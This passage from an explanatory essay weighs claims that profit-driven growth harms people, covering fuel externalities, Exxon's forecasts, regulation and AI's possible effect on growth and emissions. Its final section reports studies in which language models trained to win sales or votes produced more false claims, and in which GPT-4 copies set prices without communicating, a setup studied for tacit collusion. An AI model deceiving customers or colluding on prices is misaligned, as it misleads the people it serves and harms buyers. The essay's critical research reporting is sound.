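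Hagens readily accepted the point. It fits his 2020 paper, which describes the economy's direction as a side effect of people's separate goals. But he also calls growth the goal of the whole economy.

Cases where a narrow goal conflicts with total growth can show which description is right. In April 2020 the oil exporters of OPEC and their allies agreed to cut production by nearly 10 million barrels a day, about a tenth of the world's supply, to stop the price from collapsing. Monopolies also hold back output to keep prices up. A system whose objective was to use as much energy as possible would have no reason to do this, but actors pursuing revenue would. So Schmachtenberger seems to be right about companies and about countries that sell oil.

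He goes too far when he says that nobody pursues the growth of the whole economy. Finance ministers do, because growth brings in taxes and makes debts and pensions easier to pay. Growth is an explicit numerical objective for them, but only for their own countries, and no government has the job of making the world economy grow.

If growth is mostly a by-product of rivalry, the rivals will keep competing even if governments drop their growth targets. They need an agreement that restrains all of them at once. Schmachtenberger's example is the Sabbath. A trader who rests one day a week loses business to one who doesn't, unless the law makes everybody rest on the same day. He thinks such agreements are feasible within a country, where the state can enforce them, but much harder between countries.

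But rivalry can't be the whole explanation. Medieval lords were as narrow in their goals and as jealous of their rivals as any modern company, yet they fought over land for centuries while output per person barely rose. When there is little new wealth to gain, rivals take it from each other. Schmachtenberger's account therefore also needs better technology and cheap energy to explain how rivalry produces growth, and those are the parts of Hagens' account that he had set out to find a deeper cause for.

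## How far do profit and growth depart from what is good for people?

We can measure growth's effects on people, at least roughly, whether growth is a goal or a by-product. To do so, we first have to decide whose interests count.

A shopper in a rich country can buy a whole chicken for less than an hour's pay. That is very good for the shopper but terrible for the chicken, which probably spent its six weeks of life in a crowded shed. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year, and the animals' suffering affects prices only as much as buyers or lawmakers care about it. Someone too poor to buy the chicken also has little influence on prices, because markets weight people's wants by their wealth.

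Future generations have no money to spend today, but markets sometimes serve them anyway. The owner of a forest may look after it because buyers will still want timber in 30 years. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so nobody has this reason to protect it.

### What fossil fuels cost other people

The best estimates of external harm concern fossil fuels. *Mandatory Disclosure Would Reveal Corporate Carbon Damages* (Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer, 2023) estimates the damage from the direct emissions of about 15,000 listed companies as a share of each company's operating profit. It values emissions at the social cost of carbon, which is the money value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, including ruined crops, flooded property and deaths from heat. At $190 a tonne, a company that emits 230,000 tonnes and makes an operating profit of $100 million does $43.7 million of damage, or about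 44% of its profit.

That is also the average across all the companies. But a few heavy polluters pull the average up, and the median is only 3.6%, according to Breuer's employer, the University of Mannheim (2023). In a later summary, *What might disclosure rules reveal about corporate carbon damages?* (2025), the three economists report that utilities, materials, energy and transport account for 89% of the damage. Most of the emissions figures are estimates, because most companies don't report their emissions.

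These figures can't show who is to blame. The economist Paul Romer gave the Associated Press (2023) the example of his move from New York to Boston. The removal van's emissions counted against the moving company, but those from driving his books up himself did not. If a penalty put the company out of business, he would drive everything himself and the emissions would be the same. The method also favours oil companies, because emissions from the petrol their customers burn don't count as the companies' direct emissions.

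*Underpriced and Overused* (Black, Celniak and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compares what users in 170 countries pay for fuel with its full cost, including climate damage, deaths from air pollution, traffic jams and road accidents. In 2024, users paid $6.7 trillion less than the full cost, a gap equal to 5.8% of world output. About $0.3 trillion of that gap is uncollected consumption tax, which isn't a harm to outsiders.

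For carbon they used about $85 a tonne, which is the price that would limit warming to 2°C at the lowest cost according to models, rather than an estimate of damage. The world emits about 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels, so each extra dollar per tonne adds roughly $37 billion to the total. The table uses this to show how far both results depend on the carbon price. Only the 44% and the $6.7 trillion are published figures, and the rest are rescaled from them.

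| Assumed cost per tonne | Average carbon damage as a share of profit | Unpriced costs of fossil fuels, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| $51 | 12% | $5.4 trillion |
| $85 | 20% | $6.7 trillion |
| $190 | 44% | $10.6 trillion |
| $250 | 58% | $12.8 trillion |

The US government has estimated the damage from emitting a ton of carbon dioxide at both $51 and $190. Much of the gap comes from discounting, the practice of counting future harm for less than present harm. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $52 today. At 2%, it counts as $138. The $51 estimate used a rate of 3% and the $190 estimate used about 2%, so the result depends heavily on how much weight future generations are given.

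Estimates of the damage also depend on how much weight they give the poor. Black and colleagues value preventing a death at $7.8 million in the United States and $5.4 million in Japan, but at less in countries with lower incomes. India and Vietnam have dirty air and many people breathing it, yet the estimated damage per unit of coal is lower there than in Japan. Economists defend this method because poorer people can't afford to pay as much to reduce a risk. But a critic would say that markets already give too little weight to people with less money, and this measure of market failure does the same.

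Fixing the problem would gain the world less than $6.7 trillion, because burning fuel also does people good. In the factory example, the harm was 60, but the best correction improved the overall result by only 18. Black and colleagues estimate that charging the full cost of fuel would bring environmental benefits worth 5% of world output in 2035, at an economic cost of 1.8%. The net gain of 3.2% is about as much as the world economy grows in an ordinary year, and 1.1 million fewer people a year would die from air pollution. On these assumptions, the economy is seriously misaligned over fuel but far from doing more harm than good. A small chance of catastrophic warming, which economists don't know how to price, could change that conclusion.

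### What Exxon knew

Exxon went further than the factory owner who ignored the people downstream. Its scientists predicted the harm from its products quite accurately, while its executives told the public that such predictions were impossible.

In 1977 James Black, a scientist at Exxon, briefed the company's management committee on the prospect of a "super-interglacial", a period hotter than any in at least 150,000 years. By 1982 the company had its own forecast of warming, and a graph of it circulated widely among managers in a briefing marked as proprietary.

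Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, checked how accurate these forecasts were. They found 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003 in 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners. The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. Ten of the 16 agreed with the record within the margin of error, and 12 did after they adjusted for differences between the expected and actual build-up of greenhouse gases.

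They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with that of a forecast of no temperature change. If the world warms by 0.20°C a decade, a forecast of 0.15°C has a quarter of the error of a no-change forecast, so its skill is 75%. The 16 projections averaged 67%, and those from the company's own models averaged 72%. Eighteen projections by academic and government scientists averaged 69%. The 1982 graph scored 82%, but the earliest projection scored 22% because it predicted too much warming.

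In public the company said something different. Its strategy, as described in an internal memo from 1988, was to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not yet understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how a climate with 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from one with 450, because the models weren't good enough. The graph from 1982 showed that it would be 1.3°C warmer.

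ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. Its spokesman told Scientific American that the company's understanding had developed along with everyone else's and that it had made more than 50 peer-reviewed papers publicly available. This is a good answer to the charge that the company hid its research, but it doesn't explain why executives contradicted that research. Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell the companies' shares. This is a reason to check which quotations they chose, but it doesn't affect the skill scores, which anyone can recalculate.

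If academic and government scientists knew as much as Exxon, governments could have acted without its help. Gavin Schmidt, who directs a NASA climate institute, told AFP (2023) that "naming and shaming" oil companies wouldn't solve the problem, because people, industries and cities use their products.

The case counts against Chiang's hope that companies would "wake up" to the consequences of what they do. Exxon learned of the consequences early from its own staff, but it had no financial reason to act on that knowledge. Scott Alexander gave the same explanation for why Facebook doesn't act on what its employees know.

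### Benefits that escape prices

Prices leave out benefits too. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created for society between 1948 and 2001. A revised version of his paper, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), adds estimates for separate industries and reaches the same conclusion.

Nordhaus looked at how much of the gain from higher productivity companies kept as profit and how much they passed on in lower prices. He estimated that innovators capture about 7% of the benefit at first, and that this share shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals copy them. Society keeps the benefit long after the profit has gone. If the benefit lasts forever and future gains are discounted at 9% a year, the innovator's share is

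7% × 9 / (9 + 20) ≈ 2.2%

At a discount rate of 3%, it would be only 0.9%. A low discount rate therefore makes both climate damage and the unpaid benefits of invention look larger.

Some of these benefits aren't externalities in the strict sense, because they go to the innovator's own customers. But competitors who copy the idea, and the people who buy from them, pay the innovator nothing. Nordhaus also counts anything that raises measured productivity as a benefit to society, so he would count a better way to drill for oil without subtracting the harm from the carbon emissions.

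These benefits don't cancel out the harm from pollution. A company guided by profit will invent too little, because it can't collect most of the value of its inventions, and pollute too much, because it doesn't pay for the damage. A government can correct both problems by funding research and taxing carbon. The benefits do matter for judging whether growth has been good for people overall, and by that measure its record is impressive.

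World life expectancy rose from about 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023. The number of people living on less than $3 a day, the World Bank's current line for extreme poverty, fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to about 800 million in 2025, even though the world's population grew by nearly 3 billion. An economic system with those results is hard to describe as simply hostile to people.

It is less clear how much credit profit and growth deserve. The demographer Samuel Preston showed in 1975 that countries in the 1960s had much longer life expectancy than countries with the same income had in the 1930s. He attributed 75–90% of the worldwide improvement in life expectancy to causes other than a country's own income, such as vaccines, insecticides and better public health. Markets contributed more to the fall in poverty, but much of that fall took place in China, where the state directed much of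 the investment. Growth made sewers and clinics affordable, but people still had to decide to build them.

### Does more money still make people happier?

Hagens thinks rich countries gain little from further growth, because well-being levels off once people have met their basic needs. A 2010 study by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton supported a version of this. Americans' everyday feelings stopped improving once household income reached about $75,000, though their ratings of their lives as a whole kept rising with income.

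In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau when he used a phone app to ask more than 33,000 working Americans how they felt at random moments of the day. Average happiness kept rising with income well above $75,000. He and Kahneman then reanalysed his data, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they reported that happiness stops rising at about $100,000 only for the least happy fifth of people. For everyone else it keeps rising, and among the happiest it rises faster. The earlier study had asked yes-or-no questions to which most people gave the happy answer, so it could detect misery but not degrees of happiness.

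So the plateau is mostly gone, but the effect of money is small. Median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Income doubles a little over four times across that range, so each doubling corresponds to just over one point. Because each doubling makes about the same difference, an extra $1,000 should do far more for someone who earns $10,000 than for someone who earns $100,000.

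The study doesn't settle Hagens' argument about rank either, because it compares richer and poorer people at the same time, and richer people have both more money and higher status. Changes over time are a better test. American output per person has more than doubled since 1972, when a large national survey began asking people how happy they were, but reported happiness has not risen. Other economists point out that people in rich countries are usually more satisfied with their lives than people in poor ones, which would be hard to explain if only rank within a country mattered. Growth still seems well worth having in poor countries, while its effect on happiness in rich ones is uncertain and probably modest.

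### Can governments correct the system?

Bostrom's paperclip machine would stop anyone from changing its goal. Companies resist too, but governments have often managed to change what is profitable.

Their clearest success was the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in fridges and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, questioned the science and opposed regulation for years. But in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs, and the next year DuPont announced that it would stop making them. Every country has since joined the treaty, and they have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica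 by about 2066.

DuPont could still pursue profit, because it could sell the replacements and the treaty restrained its competitors too. Schmachtenberger thinks this kind of agreement between rivals is hard to reach across borders. This one worked partly because members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Many of the replacement gases turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

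Fossil fuels are a much harder case. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and fridges worked well without them, whereas the world still gets most of its energy from fossil fuels. Economists' usual remedy is a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for each tonne they emit. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt et al., 2024) combined 80 studies of 21 such schemes. At least 17 of the schemes had reduced emissions, by 5–21% compared with what would have happened otherwise. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results lowered the range to 4–15%.

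Those are good results for prices that were mostly low. But the World Bank reported in 2025 that carbon prices covered only about 28% of global emissions. Cutting those emissions by 4–15% reduces the global total by only 1–4%. Black and colleagues estimate that limiting warming to 2°C would require emissions in 2035 to be 19% lower than under present policies, and that current national pledges would lower them by 7%.

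Lobbying explains part of the shortfall. In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode measured its effect on the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have set up a national carbon market in the United States but failed in 2010. They used share prices and betting odds on the bill to estimate how much each listed company stood to gain or lose, and compared this with its spending on lobbying. Companies lobbied on both sides, but those that expected to lose were more effective. Lobbying reduced the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points, at an expected cost of $60 billion in climate damage. Even so, the size of the reduction suggests that the bill might well have failed without any lobbying.

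The evidence on regulatory capture is mixed, and regulators who hope for a job in the industry aren't always lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, found that those who went on to work for law firms had often been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because toughness showed their skill.

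Companies can also fight a rule after it has passed. Greenstone and colleagues wrote their study as a preview of an SEC proposal to make listed companies report their emissions. The SEC adopted a weaker version in 2024, and opponents challenged it in court. In 2025, under a new administration, the SEC stopped defending the rule.

Courts may offer another way to make companies pay. Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies over the local costs of climate change, and the US Supreme Court heard the companies' attempt to block the case in October 2026. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that the ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, has asked the court to hold that federal law rules out such claims. The justices seemed split at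 the hearing, according to ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026).

Voters resist correction as well, because they want cheap fuel. When energy prices jumped in 2022, governments held them down, and Black and colleagues put spending on fuel subsidies that year at $1.4 trillion. Many governments are doing the same in the 2026 energy crisis, with price caps and tax cuts, according to IISD's *Fossil Fuel Subsidies Explained*. Such subsidies are a poor way to help people who can't afford to heat their homes, since only 8 cents of each dollar reach the poorest fifth of households. Black and colleagues estimate that governments could typically compensate those households for losing the subsidies with about 9% of the money saved.

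## Does AI speed up growth and resource extraction?

After decades of climate policy, carbon prices still cover little more than a quarter of the world's emissions. If AI made the economy grow much faster while coverage was still this low, the harm that prices leave out would probably grow too. Hagens and Schmachtenberger expect this to happen.

In a 2023 discussion with Schmachtenberger, Hagens compared AI to pressing the "turbo button" in a video game. AI would make the superorganism's existing processes more efficient, which would speed them up and release more carbon. The two then discussed a mine whose owner leaves the ore in the ground because extracting it would cost slightly more than it would sell for. If AI lowered that cost a little, the mine would open, adding to both growth and pollution. Hagens thought such effects would do more environmental harm than AI's own use of power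 and water.

Both men call this a Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Greater efficiency doesn't always increase total consumption. If software cuts a haulage firm's fuel use per kilometre by 20%, the firm will use less fuel overall unless its lorries drive at least 25% further. The mine is a better example for their argument than the steam engine, because a company that can dig up ore more cheaply rarely has a reason to dig up less.

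Schmachtenberger calls AI an "accelerant" of the world's other dangers because it combines with every other technology. AI can help with drones, weapons, advertising and finance, whereas a nuclear weapon doesn't help anyone design a better drone. He also counts an autonomous AI with its own goals as a further risk, so he doesn't think AI only amplifies existing dangers.

Hagens returned to the subject in a February 2026 reply to an essay on technology's "adolescence" by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had described powerful AI as a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre. Hagens compared these geniuses with his 500 billion fossil workers and called AI the superorganism's "cognitive layer", joined to muscles that run on fossil fuel. He accepted that aligning AI models matters, but said institutions were "the real alignment layer", meaning the courts, regulators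 and company rules that decide who may use AI, for what, and who pays when it does harm.

Hagens also objected to the future he thought Amodei was aiming for, in which output grows by 10–20% a year. He said output would then double every five to ten years, but it would double every 7.3 years at 10% and every 3.8 years at 20%. Amodei was also less definite than Hagens implies. According to Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Amodei suggested such growth was plausible once AI meaningfully speeds up science, in a passage about what would happen to workers.

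If the energy used per dollar of output kept falling by 2% a year, 10% annual growth would double the world's energy use in about nine years. Hagens asks whether such growth is physically possible and whether it would hasten ecological damage. An energy shortage that cut the growth short would also reduce the damage.

### When is a faster factory worse?

Suppose AI halves the costs of the factory in the earlier example, so that making *q* units costs *q*²/4 instead of *q*²/2. Each unit still sells for 10, so the owner now makes 20 units instead of 10. The table shows the results when each unit does 6 of harm to people downstream and when it does 4.

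| Cost of *q* units | Harm per unit | Units made | Profit | Harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q*²/2 | 6 | 10 | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| *q*²/4 | 6 | 20 | 100 | 120 | −20 |
| *q*²/2 | 4 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| *q*²/4 | 4 | 20 | 100 | 80 | 20 |

Cheaper production doubles the net loss in one case and the net gain in the other. The owner makes an average of 5 per unit both before and after, so producing more makes things worse only where the harm per unit is greater than 5. "AI strengthens the existing economy" is therefore bad news only for someone who already thinks the activity it strengthens does more harm than good.

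The example assumes every unit does the same harm, which is often untrue of pollution. A river may absorb a little waste but not twice as much. If the first ten units did 4 of harm each and the next ten did 8 each, the cheaper factory would turn a net gain of 10 into a net loss of 20.

The factory example also shows why Hagens cares so much about institutions. If the owner has to pay 6 for each unit's harm, the old factory makes four units, for a net gain of 8, and the new one makes eight, for a net gain of 16. The charge improves the outcome by 18 with the old technology and by 36 with the new. So as the technology improves, good rules become more valuable, but the owner also gains more from lobbying successfully against them.

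Even with the charge, total harm rises from 24 to 48. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes capping resource use to prevent such increases. A cap of four units would hold the harm at 24 and raise the net gain from 8 to 12. The charge would produce a larger net gain, but a cap is safer when nobody knows how quickly the harm will grow.

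For real companies, the closest figure is the estimate that listed firms' direct carbon emissions, valued at $190 a tonne, do damage worth 44% of their operating profits. The break-even point would be 100%, so by this crude test, speeding up the average company would do more good than harm. But a few industries do most of the damage, so the effect depends on which ones AI speeds up. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, cites data showing that people use Anthropic's model Claude mostly for software, technical writing and analysis. None of these pollutes much directly, though some of the work may be for polluting industries such as oil.

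### How much growth could AI add?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, has modeled something close to Hagens' turbo button. In *GATE* (2025), investment buys computing power, which automates more tasks. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more computing power.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the resulting growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. With the model's default settings, the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. They then added three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers cannot move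 to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

Automating 30% of work can produce such numbers for a short time. If everything takes ten hours of work to make, and AI takes over three of those hours at almost no cost, the same workers can make 43% more. If the change takes two years, the economy grows by about 20% a year, but then growth falls back until AI can do more of the work. Keeping up a high growth rate for decades, as Amodei's figure requires, is much harder.

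Economists' main objection is that the tasks AI can't do will hold back the rest. As automated products get cheaper, people spend more of their money on things that still need human work, and those increasingly limit how fast the whole economy can grow. This is called the Baumol effect. Potlogea and Ho found it weaker than they had expected, but a commenter on the LessWrong post *On Not Feeling the AGI* argued that the model's design excludes it. *GATE* does let unautomated tasks slow production, but acknowledges that it omits links between different kinds of goods that could make the effect more severe.

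Other critics think the model is too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, wrote in a review that some of its assumptions amount to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people. Even if a bottleneck does limit growth, the limit could be high. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still have to check AI's work, so even if 99% of a job is automated, the last 1% will limit output. By the ten-hour calculation, output could still rise a hundredfold before reaching that limit. This rules out infinite growth but would do little to ease Hagens's concerns.

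GATE doesn't help decide whether the growth would be good for people, because it replaces companies and governments with a single benevolent planner who tries to maximize consumption over time. The economist Ben Golub pointed out in his review that AI research can also do harm that the companies doing it don't bear, so slowing it down might benefit society. Hagens' argument is about this gap between private and public interests.

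*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes three scenarios for the United States without assigning them probabilities. In these scenarios, output in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would have been without the effects of AI. In the most extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year, which is within Amodei's range.

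In that scenario, wages in jobs that AI doesn't affect directly, such as construction, end up 34% higher than they would have been without AI. Physical work becomes more valuable when AI does more of the thinking, because people still have to build what AI designs. Demand for concrete and copper might therefore rise, which would support Hagens. But the model leaves out advances in robotics, and robots could do much of that physical work.

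At the other extreme, the US Congressional Budget Office assumes that generative AI will raise output by about 1% by 2036, according to the bank BMO. O'Neill and colleagues say most of the disagreement arises because the low estimates are based on existing AI models, while the high ones assume AI that can do nearly everything people can.

### What has AI done to growth so far?

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). That is fast, but quarterly growth varies a lot, and the rate was only 0.2% at the end of 2025. Output per hour of work is a better guide to whether AI is making people more productive. It rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to its average annual growth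 since the 1940s.

Even that modest rise may come partly from giving workers more equipment. Economists separate this from better ways of working by calculating total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from all its labour and capital together. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) put the chance that the country had entered a period of rapid productivity growth at 57% based on output per hour and 21% based on total factor productivity. The same gap appeared in the mid-1990s, shortly before the computer boom became clear in the statistics, so a low estimate now doesn't rule out a boom later.

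So far, AI has contributed to growth mainly through companies' spending on building it, which Soto and colleagues call a buildout phase. They found that productivity grows faster in industries more exposed to AI, but the gap has been fairly steady over time, so AI probably isn't the cause. Much of the equipment is imported, so Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) describes the net contribution of AI investment to American output as modest.

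The buildout also takes resources away from other uses. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that businesses in some areas can't find construction workers. Hagens similarly says that AI is pricing other users out of energy and materials. This displacement limits how much the buildout speeds up growth, because a data centre that replaces an office block adds less to total construction than one built in addition to it.

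Hagens suspects that governments are betting on AI because they see no other way to outgrow their debts, though he admits this is partly speculation. In the short run, AI spending may be making those debts more expensive. Baker says the interest rate on ten-year US government debt has risen by about one percentage point over the past year, and that many people blame AI spending for most of the rise. He isn't convinced, and thinks the reason may be that investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates high.

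Worldwide figures show no sudden acceleration either. In 2025 the economy and its energy use grew at ordinary rates, and carbon emissions barely rose. In the 2023 conversation, Hagens wondered why climate campaigners weren't discussing AI's potential to raise atmospheric carbon dioxide to 500 parts per million within a decade. The level that year was about 421, so reaching 500 would require a rise of almost 8 parts per million a year, roughly three times the usual rate. By 2025 the level had reached about 427.

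### Why the effects may come slowly

AI has improved much faster than these statistics. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer an explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and on open-ended ones.

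Soto and colleagues describe the same problem inside a firm. If programmers write code 10% faster but the firm takes as long as before to test it and train customers, the firm won't sell 10% more software. A firm also has to connect AI to its own records and systems, which can be expensive. Many firms that say they use AI don't yet use it much.

Another commenter on *On Not Feeling the AGI* argued that this may not last, because an AI as capable as a person would itself work to make things function, so the company wouldn't have to reorganise everything around it. This is a good reply when the obstacle is a badly organised database, but less convincing for a planning inquiry, a shortage of transformers or a village that doesn't want to move.

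Mining has many obstacles of the second kind. A new mine usually takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production, because the company has to drill test holes, get permits, raise money and build roads and power lines. AI that finds the ore in a week would shorten only the search. The institutions that Hagens wants to reform therefore also delay the process he fears, either because they are protecting people or because they work slowly.

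### Mines and oil wells

Mining companies have used automation to cut costs for years. Rio Tinto reported that in 2017 each of its self-driving trucks at iron ore mines in Western Australia worked about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver, at about 15% lower cost. Hauling is only part of the cost of ore, so the percentage saving on ore was smaller. But this is the kind of saving that would make Schmachtenberger's mine profitable.

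Oil companies use AI to interpret seismic surveys, which map underground rock with sound waves, and to guide their drills. In 2019 Microsoft forecast that technology it was selling to ExxonMobil could help the company produce up to 50,000 more barrels a day by 2025 from the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico. That would be about 0.05% of world oil production.

In a broader estimate from 2024, Goldman Sachs analysts thought AI could lower the break-even price of new oil projects by about $5 a barrel. If the market price also fell by $5, from $70 to $65, oil would be 7% cheaper. If people eventually buy 3% more oil for every 10% fall in its price, the world would then use about 2% more, and burning the extra oil would release roughly 0.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

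This would be a little under 1% of the world's emissions from energy, or about as much as the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects from powering all the world's data centres in 2035. That supports Hagens' view that the indirect effects matter, but it is far from a catastrophe, and it may not happen. Oil exporters could cut production to keep the price up, as they did in 2020, and electric cars could reduce demand.

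Extraction can also help replace fossil fuels. KoBold Metals, a Californian company, uses AI to decide where to drill at a large copper deposit in Zambia. Power lines, wind turbines and electric cars all need copper, and Hagens himself warns that there won't be enough of it. By the standard of the factory example, a copper mine that damages the land around it could still be well worth speeding up if it lets people burn much less oil. People living beside the mine would still bear more than their share of the harm.

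### Can AI make growth cleaner?

Schmachtenberger agrees that AI could help the environment, for example through better batteries, crops that store more carbon, meat grown from cells and supply chains that use less energy. He expects markets to turn these improvements into more consumption, but whether they do depends on how large the savings are and how much extra growth comes with them.

In a 2025 report on energy and AI, the IEA estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and that their consumption would more than double by 2030. It expected emissions from generating their power to rise from about 180 million tonnes a year to 300 million in 2035. It also estimated that wide adoption of existing AI uses, such as adjusting the heating in buildings and reducing wasted fuel in factories, could cut the world's energy-related emissions in 2035 by about 1.4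 billion tonnes, or 5%. The IEA warned that wide adoption was not guaranteed, and that people might respond to the savings by using more energy.

The possible reduction in emissions is several times larger than the data centres' own emissions. But O'Neill and colleagues point out that, although over 80% of studies portray AI's effect on the environment as positive, most of them look at particular uses and neglect AI's effect on the economy as a whole. If AI reduces emissions per dollar of output by 5% but raises output by 5.3%, total emissions stay about the same.

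The table combines the IEA's 5% saving with the three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues. The scenarios are for the United States in 2030 and the IEA's estimate is for the world in 2035, so the results show only the relative size of the two effects.

| Extra output from AI | Change in emissions if extra output is as carbon-heavy as the rest | Change in emissions if it is half as carbon-heavy |
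|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | −3.5% | −4.2% |
| 8.3% | +2.9% | −1.1% |
| 32% | +25% | +10% |

If AI adds little to growth, even ordinary energy savings outweigh the effect. In the middle scenario, the answer depends on what people buy with their extra income. A family that spends it on piano lessons adds far less carbon than one that spends it on flights. Only the extreme scenario clearly supports Hagens' fear, and a change that large would probably also bring new energy technology, which the table doesn't include. Faster growth would also make it easier to pay for solar panels and power lines, though people might not spend the money that way.

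Schmachtenberger doubts that markets can ever handle this well. He says that if people had to pay the real cost of things, the market as we know it would collapse. He considers having a central AI system track every side effect and run the economy instead, but thinks this would be a dystopia with no check on the system's power. He hopes for some wiser form of collective decision-making that avoids both.

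He is too pessimistic about prices, at least for fossil fuels. The International Monetary Fund study of fuel costs found that the environmental benefits of charging the full price would far exceed the economic cost, which the study put at 1.8% of world output in 2035. If AI added even half a percentage point a year to growth, the economy would make up that cost in about four years. Voters might not accept the higher fuel prices, though.

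## Do AI companies and their systems take on the profit motive?

Software that writes advertisements or sets prices makes some of the choices that employees used to make. A salesman under pressure to sell more may still refuse to lie about the product. If a company replaces him with a language model, it matters whether the model will lie to increase sales.

### Training a model to sell

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. (The title refers to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander in which Moloch stands for competition that forces everyone to sacrifice something they value.) Each model wrote competing sales pitches for 1,024 electronic products from Amazon. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities and chose between the pitches. El and Zou then trained each model on its winning pitches, and in one version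 also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They did the same with election statements and social media posts. GPT-4o then checked what the trained models wrote about new products, candidates and news stories.

Dishonesty mostly increased, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In one case, a news article reported at least 78 deaths, and the trained model's post gave 80. In another, a sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

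Some of the headline figures are less dramatic than they sound. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57%, but only from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from about 9 pitches to 15 out of 1,024. That version of Qwen also made almost no extra sales. For elections, the abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. Training made Llama's social media posts more accurate. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and education instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populist language still increased, but election disinformation on average did not.

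The experiment is also weaker evidence about competition than its title suggests. A monopolist could train a model on the pitches its customers liked best and get the same result. The likely cause is a reward that counted persuasion and ignored truth. If so, an obvious remedy is to discard winning pitches that contain false claims before training on them. El and Zou suggest using their checks during training, but they didn't try it. Their customers also couldn't return a case that turned out not to be silicone. Human readers preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, but they didn't receive the products either.

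### High prices without an agreement

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) varied only the model's instructions, not its training. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each copy could see both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn, but the copies couldn't communicate with each other. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority and didn't suggest cooperating with the rival.

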